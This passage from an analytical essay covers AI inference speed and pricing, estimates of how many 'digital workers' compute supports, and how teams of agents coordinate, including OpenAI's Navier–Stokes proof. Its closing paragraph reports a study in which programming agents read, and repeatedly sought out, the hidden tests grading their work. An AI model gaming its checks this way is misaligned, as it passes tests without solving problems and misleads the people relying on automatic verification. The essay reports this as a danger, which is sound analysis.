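The last column overstates how fast the models are relative to people. People think in fragments, and the figure of 380 words per minute includes only those fragments. Expanded into full sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words per minute. Models write out most of their reasoning at length. Compared with that rate, Opus 5 at standard speed is slower than a person, while Ultrafast is about eight times faster.

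Running a model faster costs extra, though less than it used to. When Anthropic launched a 2.5-times-faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that it cost six times the normal price. By late 2026 the same speed-up cost twice the normal price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 per million tokens written at standard speed and $80 in fast mode. OpenAI charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra at standard speed, $100 in fast mode and $300 in Ultrafast. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March.

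Under Steinhardt's rule, a copy that is 2.5 times faster should cost about 1.6 times as much per token, and one that is 14 times faster should cost about 3.7 times as much. Current prices are fairly close to these figures, but they only weakly support the rule because they include a profit margin and Ultrafast runs on different chips. They do suggest that customers can now buy a large increase in speed for a less than proportional increase in price.

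### From tokens to finished tasks

A copy that writes 14 times faster doesn't finish its work 14 times sooner. Much of what a model writes is reasoning that the user never sees. If a model running at 53 tokens per second reasons for 20,000 tokens before giving a 500-token answer, the user waits more than six minutes, and the model spends under ten seconds of that writing the answer.

Agents lose more time waiting for tools, programs and replies. The chips also have to process each result before the model can continue. In the coding sessions that Artificial Analysis recorded, most turns were short, often only a few hundred tokens. At 60 tokens per second, a 300-token turn takes five seconds to write, and the benchmark's middle tier allows up to five more seconds before the first token appears.

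In a small test, the software company WorkOS timed whole agent runs on OpenAI's models, four through the ordinary programming interface and four through Codex, OpenAI's coding service. Runs took 1,544 seconds through the programming interface and 2,230 seconds through Codex. Including pauses, the agents averaged 39 tokens per second through the interface and 28 through Codex, so each run produced around 60,000 tokens.

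Suppose an agent writes 60,000 tokens while fixing a bug. It also makes 40 tool calls of three seconds each, runs a two-minute test suite four times, and waits ten minutes for a colleague to answer a question.

| Part of the task | At 50 tokens per second | At 125 | At 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and writing | 20 min | 8 min | 1.3 min |
| Short tool calls | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Running the tests | 8 min | 8 min | 8 min |
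| Waiting for the reply | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| **Total** | **40 min** | **28 min** | **21.3 min** |

Generating tokens 15 times faster makes the task less than twice as fast. Without the question to the colleague, the total time would fall from 30 minutes to 11.3, making the task about 2.7 times as fast. The general form of this limit is called Amdahl's law. At 750 tokens per second, the operator would gain more by speeding up the tests than by buying a faster model.

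A model can also finish sooner by taking fewer or better steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* estimates from a simulation that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. Astra also scored higher, 72.6% against 65.7%. Anthropic lets users lower a model's effort setting so that it reasons for less time, and its *Fast mode* guide suggests combining lower effort with fast mode for simple tasks. The guide recommends standard speed for long tasks that the agent does alone. Nobody is waiting for those, and the money saved can pay for more copies.

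### Where speed is worth more than numbers

Customers put a high value on speed. To explain the speeds providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to the customer rises roughly with the cube of the speed of delivery, so a token delivered twice as fast would be worth about eight times as much. This is an average inferred from market data, and the value of speed varies greatly with the task.

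Sequential work gains the most from speed. A proof that needs 10 million tokens of connected reasoning would take one copy about 52 hours at 53 tokens per second, and under four hours at 750. A thousand slower copies could each try a different approach, which helps if nobody knows which one will work, but none would finish its own chain of reasoning any sooner. OpenAI says its research staff used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and that with Ultrafast they have begun to fit several rounds into a working day.

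Speed matters when responding to a cyberattack because the attacker sets the deadline. Suppose an intruder will reach a company's customer records in ten minutes, and a model needs 30,000 tokens to read the logs and work out how the intruder got in. At 53 tokens per second, the analysis takes more than nine minutes, leaving less than a minute to act on it. At 750 tokens per second, it takes 40 seconds. Extra copies can help by checking many machines at once, but only after someone has worked out what to look for. OpenAI's engineers already use Ultrafast this way during system failures, when the evidence changes as they work, though people still decide which fix to apply.

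In financial markets, a firm benefits from being faster than its competitors. If two firms read the same announcement and reach the same conclusion, the first to trade gets most of the profit, and the second gains little from running a thousand more copies of its model. When a rival has the same model, even a small lead in speed can justify a price that would be too high for ordinary work. The trading firm Jane Street was among the first customers to test Ultrafast, although the benefit it described was to its software developers.

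Speed matters a great deal in a negotiation between two agents, but less in one with a person, because the person's replies take up most of the time. At 750 tokens per second, an agent can reason for 2,000 tokens and write a 200-token offer in about three seconds. A person needs nearly 40 seconds to read that offer, and two agents could exchange a dozen more in that time.

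## How much human work do the copies amount to?

A copy that runs continuously at 50 tokens per second writes about 4.3 million tokens a day. One common conversion equates this to the thinking 18 people do in a working day, while another equates it to only half a day of one programmer's work. Converting a number of copies into a number of workers therefore requires deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work, then allowing for the tasks that copies fail or can't attempt and the time people spend checking the results.

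### Three conversions of the same output

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with GPT-5, its leading model at the time, on tasks the model could already do. The calculation starts from the number of tokens OpenAI produced each day. OpenAI seemed to have computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, with some 44% of it serving users. Chips run well below their top speed in practice, so this came to about 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is enough to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate used traffic figures. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and business customers added about a quarter to that, for a total of 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

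| Basis of the conversion | One working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computing power of the human brain | 10^15 operations per second | about 100,000 |

The top row uses Steinhardt's figure of 500 tokens a minute over eight hours. It counts a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought.

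The middle row doesn't rely on that assumption. The research group METR times people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An hour of human thought is equivalent to roughly 30,000 tokens, so the model needed between 3 and 33 times as many. Software may be an unfavourable example, because GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than the equivalent for a human translator's thinking.

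The brain conversion gives a much lower number, partly because it compares a brain running day and night with chips running day and night. Counting eight-hour days instead would raise the result to about 350,000. The rest of the gap arises because a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second and thinks 500 tokens a minute spends about 120 trillion operations on each token, several hundred times as many as GPT-5. Nobody knows the brain's true figure well, and a model doesn't have to imitate a brain to finish a task, so this conversion deserves the least weight now that researchers can time models on real tasks.

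Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and task conversions into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It describes the brain-based figure of 100,000 as about 500 times smaller, but the difference is only 70 times. The estimate doesn't mean that OpenAI could have filled 7 million jobs, because nearly every job includes tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do. Seven million is a tiny share of the world's workforce, but it is over three times the staff of the world's largest employer. It is also enormous compared with a single profession, since the leading AI labs together employ roughly 10,000 people.

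Counting the text that agents read could change the result even more. In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed quotes figures for agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In an eight-hour run, the agents wrote about 499,000 tokens on average and read about 29 million. If only the written tokens counted as a day's work, 19 trillion tokens a day would equal 38 million workers. Including the tokens read would cut this to about 640,000. Reading also takes computing power, though much less when the chips have already stored the text, so a realistic figure lies between the two.

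### Older forecasts and newer estimates

Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 has 1.8 million copies of a model, which would do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months if they ran at five times human speed. His 25th to 75th percentile range was 400,000 to 10 million years of work. Each year means thinking 24 hours a day, so about 27 million people would have to work eight hours every day to do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months.

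Steinhardt also converted tokens at human thinking speed, so his forecast should be compared with the table's figure of 80 million, not the median of 7 million. At 19 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI would produce 1.8 million years of thought in about 25 days, so by this measure it had passed the 2030 forecast by late 2025. But Steinhardt counted only the chips from one training run, and he expected them to run a model far more capable than GPT-5. In addition, about four fifths of the tokens in the traffic estimate came from ChatGPT messages, many of which nobody would have paid a worker to answer.

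A conversion based on cost avoids having to decide what a token is worth. caseymilkweed calculated that about $80 of model usage replaced 13 hours of human labour on software tasks that models could complete, or roughly $6 an hour. An hour on an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost twice that, so one H100 could do two hours of expert work per hour. The world had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024, enough for 8 million experts at any moment, which the blogger put at about 1% of a billion knowledge workers. Chips can run 168 hours a week, though, so the full-time equivalent is nearer 34 million people, or about 3%. The result also depends on the rental price. If an H100 cost $3 an hour, $6 would rent it for two hours, and the number of experts would fall to a quarter.

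Several inputs to the October 2025 estimate are now out of date. Epoch AI has since put OpenAI's computing power at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, up from 1.1 million. If OpenAI's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as Li found for the world as a whole, the 7 million would become about 32 million with no change in the model. Newer models can also do more kinds of task, and they may need more or fewer tokens for each. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens written, the tokens for an hour of an engineer's work cost $1 to $10, while the engineer would earn $50 to $100. The same number of tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million, would cost $4 to $40.

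One of at least two newer estimates comes from *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on the personal website 01.me. It put the worldwide total at 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026, counting each as 57.6 million tokens written in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens per second throughout working hours. One of its three methods divided the AI companies' revenue, about $90 billion a year, by the cost of one digital employee's tokens. By the same definition, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day alone would amount to 6.6 million employees. The worldwide total therefore looks low, probably because a method based on revenue leaves out free use.

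Li and Bye forecast how many AI agents will be running the best models at once at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives their range as 33 to 171 million. Each agent can work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye multiplied by 4.2 and estimated that the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If the same hardware ran DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, the agents could work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

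These figures count only hours worked. At 50 tokens per second, an agent writes 180,000 tokens an hour, which was worth between 11 minutes and 1.8 hours of a programmer's time at GPT-5's rate. Applying that rate would widen the range to between 25 million and 1.3 billion workers. The number of agents at work also depends on demand. Li and Bye calculated that using only a fifth of the computing power to serve paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at October 2026 prices. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless customers start buying much faster, prices will fall or many of the agents will have no work.

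### The first success may be expensive

When a model first becomes able to do a task, it may need far more tokens than usual because it succeeds by reasoning at great length or trying many times. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that the first human-level systems could be scarce for this reason. If each success costs more than a person's wages, even a developer with a huge fleet can afford to run only a few copies. If a developer has enough chips for a million ordinary copies, but the new task takes a thousand times the usual computation, the fleet does the work of only a thousand copies.

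This has happened on a small scale. The ARC Prize tests models on abstract puzzles, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% by generating millions of tokens. That score cost about $200 at first and $0.67 a year later, according to Ghauri's *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year* (2025).

The price of a first success should also be compared with what a person would charge. An engineer at $75 an hour costs $3,000 a week, so a $1,000 run that replaces a week of work already costs only a third as much. Researchers can miss such successes if they test models on small budgets. Stewart notes that many programming benchmarks stop a model after $1 to $10 of computation per task. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, allows much more. It asks models to rebuild 25 real programs without seeing the source code, and the hardest would take a human engineer weeks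 or months.

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making them think for longer, in which case the customer pays for the improvement at every use. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites a reply from Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who used results from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to show that one model can match another's score while writing far less. The two positions are compatible. According to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, models do better when users spend more on each run, and the cost of reaching any given level of performance soon falls.

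Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. A budget of $1 million would pay for 1,000 such tasks now, 13,000 next year and 169,000 the year after.

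The price falls fastest at first, when Ord's problem is worst. Roodman and Bye's (2026) research summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, puts the decline at 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the pace slowed evenly between those rates, the $1,000 task would cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two. On a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost 30 cents per question with o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. High prices may therefore last only months, though that could be long enough to determine who gets the first copies.

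Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower decline than 13-fold a year across the market as a whole, using an index of models' list prices adjusted for differences in capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last six months of that period. Zhu couldn't establish any decline in the price per completed task. The task data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest options, so they can't refute the 13-fold figure. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study tracks. A customer who needs a fixed level of skill can keep switching to cheaper models, while one who always wants the best model may see little or no fall in price.

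Benchmark costs also leave out much of what customers pay for. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article listed retries, checking software and the person who approves the result, and expected the cost of finished, checkable work to fall much more slowly than benchmark costs. Another noted that investors cover AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in price.

### Failed attempts and checking time

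aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026) gives an idea of how many attempts fail. This benchmarking project at the research institute imec gave several models the same 64 real coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 40, while a model small enough for a single chip solved about a third. A plain count of copies would treat the two as equal.

Two larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, show why the failures matter separately from the successes. GLM-5.2 also solved 62.5% of the tasks and took a median of 26 minutes over each. Kimi K3 solved 86.4% but took 38 minutes. If 16 sessions run at those speeds, GLM-5.2 makes about 37 attempts an hour, of which 23 succeed and 14 fail. Kimi K3 makes 25 attempts, of which 22 succeed and 3 fail. The two produce nearly the same amount of good work, but GLM-5.2 leaves more than four times as many failures for someone to find. (Kimi K3 ran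 on hardware that cost about 20% more, and it may have seen some of the tasks in training.)

Checking the results can take up a large share of the gain. Suppose that 7 million digital workers each complete eight one-hour tasks a day, and that a person needs ten minutes to check each result. Checking all 56 million results would take 9.3 million hours, or the full working day of about 1.2 million people. If 62.5% of the results are good, the digital workers produce as much as 4.4 million people. Subtracting the 1.2 million checkers leaves a net gain equal to the work of 3.2 million people, less than half of the original 7 million. The loss is much smaller for work that a program can check, such as code with a thorough set of tests.

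Long tasks also need supervision while they are under way. Steinhardt guessed that his 2030 model could do several days' worth of human work before a person had to correct its course. At five times human speed, each copy would need a check every few hours. If the interval were five hours, 1.8 million copies would need 360,000 checks an hour.

Checking a model's work sometimes produces nothing usable. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The revision added graphs and links but had so many small errors that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Measured in hours of human work, the article would still have counted as about a day of writing.

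### Uneven skills

The conversions from tokens to workers rely heavily on software tasks, where models are strong. METR's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In February 2026, Epoch AI reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve working visually on a computer screen. A model that could handle five hours of programming might manage only three to eight minutes of such work. Ho asked agents to copy an article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack, part of a publishing job that usually takes him two hours. One agent read the text screenshot by screenshot, and another copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

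Models have improved a lot since then, but their skills are still uneven. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. This score doesn't measure the share of the work done, because someone still has to understand and repair a chart that misses a third of its requirements. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Yet *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, one of the six, has solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

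Results also depend on how hard the chosen tasks are. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on demanding professional work in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. An estimate based on an hour of those tasks would give far fewer digital workers for the same chips than one based on an hour of routine programming. Spare capacity in one field can't make up for a missing skill in another, so an employer needs a separate estimate for each kind of work.

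## What can many copies achieve together?

A developer with a thousand copies of a model can give them all the same problem and keep the best answer, give each copy a different part of a larger job, or let the copies share findings as they work. OpenAI combined these methods in September 2026, when about 10,000 agents settled a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years.

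### Repeated attempts

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in about 460. If the model solves the problem 0.1% of the time, reaching a 99% chance takes about 4,600 attempts.

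*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in public software projects. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing any fault on each attempt, 25 attempts would have fixed nearly all of them. But the chance varied between faults, and for many it was so close to zero that all 250 attempts failed.

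The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model are prone to failing together. Suppose 100 copies try only ten different ideas, and copies with the same idea succeed or fail together. If each idea has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 10% instead of 63%.

Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. The 56% counts every fault that at least one attempt fixed, whether or not a user could have told which attempt it was. Brown and colleagues note that the gain carries over directly to fields such as programming and formal proof, where a computer can check the answers. But a slightly unreliable checker can undo much of the gain. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker passes all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, and running 100,000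 attempts would not change that ratio.

When checking an attempt costs far more than making one, a better model helps more than extra copies do. This is often the case in biology, where the check is a laboratory test. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of the designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as typical, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. If designs were independent, a 99% chance of finding at least one that works would take about 19 laboratory tests at a success rate of 22%, and about 36 at a rate of 12%.

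### Dividing a task into parts

Mozilla's search of Firefox was easy to divide because its parts were independent. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes a similar search in biology. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They found an unusual pattern in the genetic code of viruses, which the company presented as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. The agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, about what ten people work in a year. A single agent running day and night would have needed more than two years.

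Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the case is weaker evidence that the agents worked out for themselves what to look for, though the speed of the search isn't in dispute.

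### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them to design aircraft and predict the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow governed by these equations can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The official problem statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down.

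OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the run. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another. It gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so that agents worked on both possible answers from the start.

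OpenAI also included some problems it considered easier, such as one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even when no outside force acts on it. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the large problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to build on. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

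The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas, which they passed on in new prompts. On 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents proved versions C and D. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, speeding up without limit even though the force on the fluid stays smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and checking it.

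The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 13 million tokens, at 41 tokens per second, and sent a message every 20 minutes. On these averages, an agent spent nearly all its time on its own work. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million possible pairs, so most pairs never communicated directly unless many messages went to large numbers of recipients.

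At human thinking speed (240,000 tokens per working day), 130 billion tokens equal about 2,200 person-years of work. At the rate GPT-5 needed for software tasks (800,000 to 8 million tokens per day of human work), they equal 65 to 650 person-years. Neither rate comes from mathematical research. Many of the tokens went into approaches that failed, but so does much of a mathematician's time.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI hasn't published the internal model's running costs, but Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or $10,000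 to $100,000 per person-year at the software rate.

### Human guidance and the dispute over credit

OpenAI's staff gave the agents a good deal of direction. They chose the problems, assigned the opposing versions, saw what the Euler result might lead to, and decided when one group should see another's ideas. The agents found the proof, but people adjusted the research programme as results came in.

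They also built on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a method for producing singularities by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions, which Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade". Their version required an irregular outside force, but the prize problem allows only a smooth one. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on this work, as did a pair of mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic.

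The rumour OpenAI had heard was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. They had worked on related problems for most of a year with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they published a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster said they had rushed to publish because word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

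Their drafts had gone into Codex, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them. He said he got no answer about training, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It conceded that de-identified data from their use of its products might have helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. A day later, it said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

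The parties also disagree about their talks before publication. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck had pushed to keep Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge works for Anthropic. OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority. It accepts that they were the first to reach the Euler result with an outside force, says its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and doesn't intend to claim the prize.

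Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was valuable because it suggested that a solution was within reach. Nobody can know in advance whether p is small or zero for an unsolved problem, and spending millions of dollars is easier to justify once someone else seems to have succeeded. Willison compares this with software security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for agents to find it.

### Sixty-four agents on a problem in graph theory

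In July 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about 50 years. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took just under an hour, with 64 agents running in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A bridge is a line whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* states that every finite graph without a bridge has a collection of closed loops that covers each line exactly twice.

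OpenAI released the full instructions as *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. Much of the prompt is about keeping the attempts independent. It instructs a root agent, which manages the others, to start with very different approaches and not to tell most agents which one currently looks best. The root agent must keep a list of the mathematical ideas in use and redirect agents if too many converge on one. It should combine ideas from different agents only after each agent has developed its own ideas far enough to expose the gaps in them. Other agents search every candidate proof for specific listed errors, such as circular reasoning.

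The prompt also includes instructions to assume that a proof exists and to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the proof as short, and says it combines and extends methods people had already tried. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested that a problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage experts from working on it. Persistence may therefore have mattered as much as the number of agents. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations.

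### Teams compared with single agents

Controlled experiments have had more mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. It compared a single agent with four types of team, all with the same total reasoning budget. In one type, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the other three, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both.

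| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Routine office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all the teams and tasks was −0.3%, but the individual results varied widely. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. The planning tasks did not have separate parts like these. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory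 and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was needed.

Agents working separately did worst at planning, web searches and software repair. Nothing in that arrangement compared or checked their answers, so the result isn't evidence against repeated attempts.

Kim and colleagues estimated that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is little left to gain and coordination still takes effort. The software repair results fit this estimate, but in office work the debating teams improved slightly on a single agent's 63%. The effect is also no longer clearly statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six sets of tasks.

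*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found a similar disadvantage for teams on questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens of reasoning, a single agent averaged 39% and the best type of team 38%. Teams led clearly only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either approach to reason properly. Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. A message that an agent writes from its context can't contain more information about the right answer than the context itself, so an agent that makes perfect use of the full text gains nothing from a summary. When the text is long or cluttered, real models use it imperfectly, and a team that filters it can match or even outperform a single agent.

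Team size also affects performance. *MECoBench* (2026) tested one to five agents in simulated physical environments with a fixed total number of steps. Performance rose with the number of agents, then levelled off and fell. Teams still coped better than single agents with tasks that involved many objects. In Kim and colleagues' tests of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size.

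All these studies divide a fixed budget among the agents, so adding an agent leaves less for the others. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, or 1,200 for each member of a team of four. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote up to about 13 million tokens each. A developer with idle chips can give every extra agent a full budget, and may accept a less efficient team if it finishes sooner. The studies are a good guide to whether to split up a small job, but they can't be used to predict what thousands of agents with large budgets will do.

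### The cost of coordination

If every agent sends a message to every other, ten agents receive 90 messages in total and 10,000 receive nearly 100 million. *s³* (2026) notes that these messages lengthen each agent's context while its token allowance stays the same. A large team is also harder to train if all its members share one reward, because each agent's actions account for less of the result. Agents that search independently have neither problem.

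*Avalon-M1* (2026) gives a simple model of the time agents spend on coordination. Suppose that staying in contact with one colleague takes a share c of an agent's time. In a team of n agents who all talk to one another, each spends c × (n − 1) of its time on coordination. If the agents report through a tree of managers instead, there are only n − 1 links. Each link takes time from two agents, so the average share is 2c × (n − 1)/n. If c is 2%, agents in a team of 51 who all talk to one another have no time left for work, while in a tree of any size the average share spent on coordination stays below 4%.

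Experiments with small organisations of agents came close to the tree structure. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Teams that coordinated very little or very heavily did worse than average. The best share for large teams was 15% to 20%, so the teams of eight coordinated too much. A tree can also lose information, because managers pass on summaries that may leave out something another agent needs.

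In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message and file access in 1,902 runs by teams of up to 16 programming agents. The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of team size, mostly because the agents began by introducing themselves. Growth levelled off in the largest teams, which used more broadcasts. Making eight agents communicate through shared files reduced the tokens they wrote by about 42% on a task that required a lot of discussion, but increased token use on a task where they already coordinated through files. Naming one agent as coordinator brought no reliable improvement.

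When eight agents shared a task with four parts, the four with nothing to do sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. In another task, eight agents each handled one step of a calculation, and all ten runs failed because the agents couldn't agree whether to round at every step or only at the end. They discussed it in every run but never settled it, because no agent was responsible for the decision.

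Destefanis and Aste also found agents reading the hidden tests that graded their work. In 244 further runs, the teams could not access the real tests but still looked for them about four times in five. This is a danger for any method that relies on automatic checking, because an agent that can read the tests may pass them without solving the problem.

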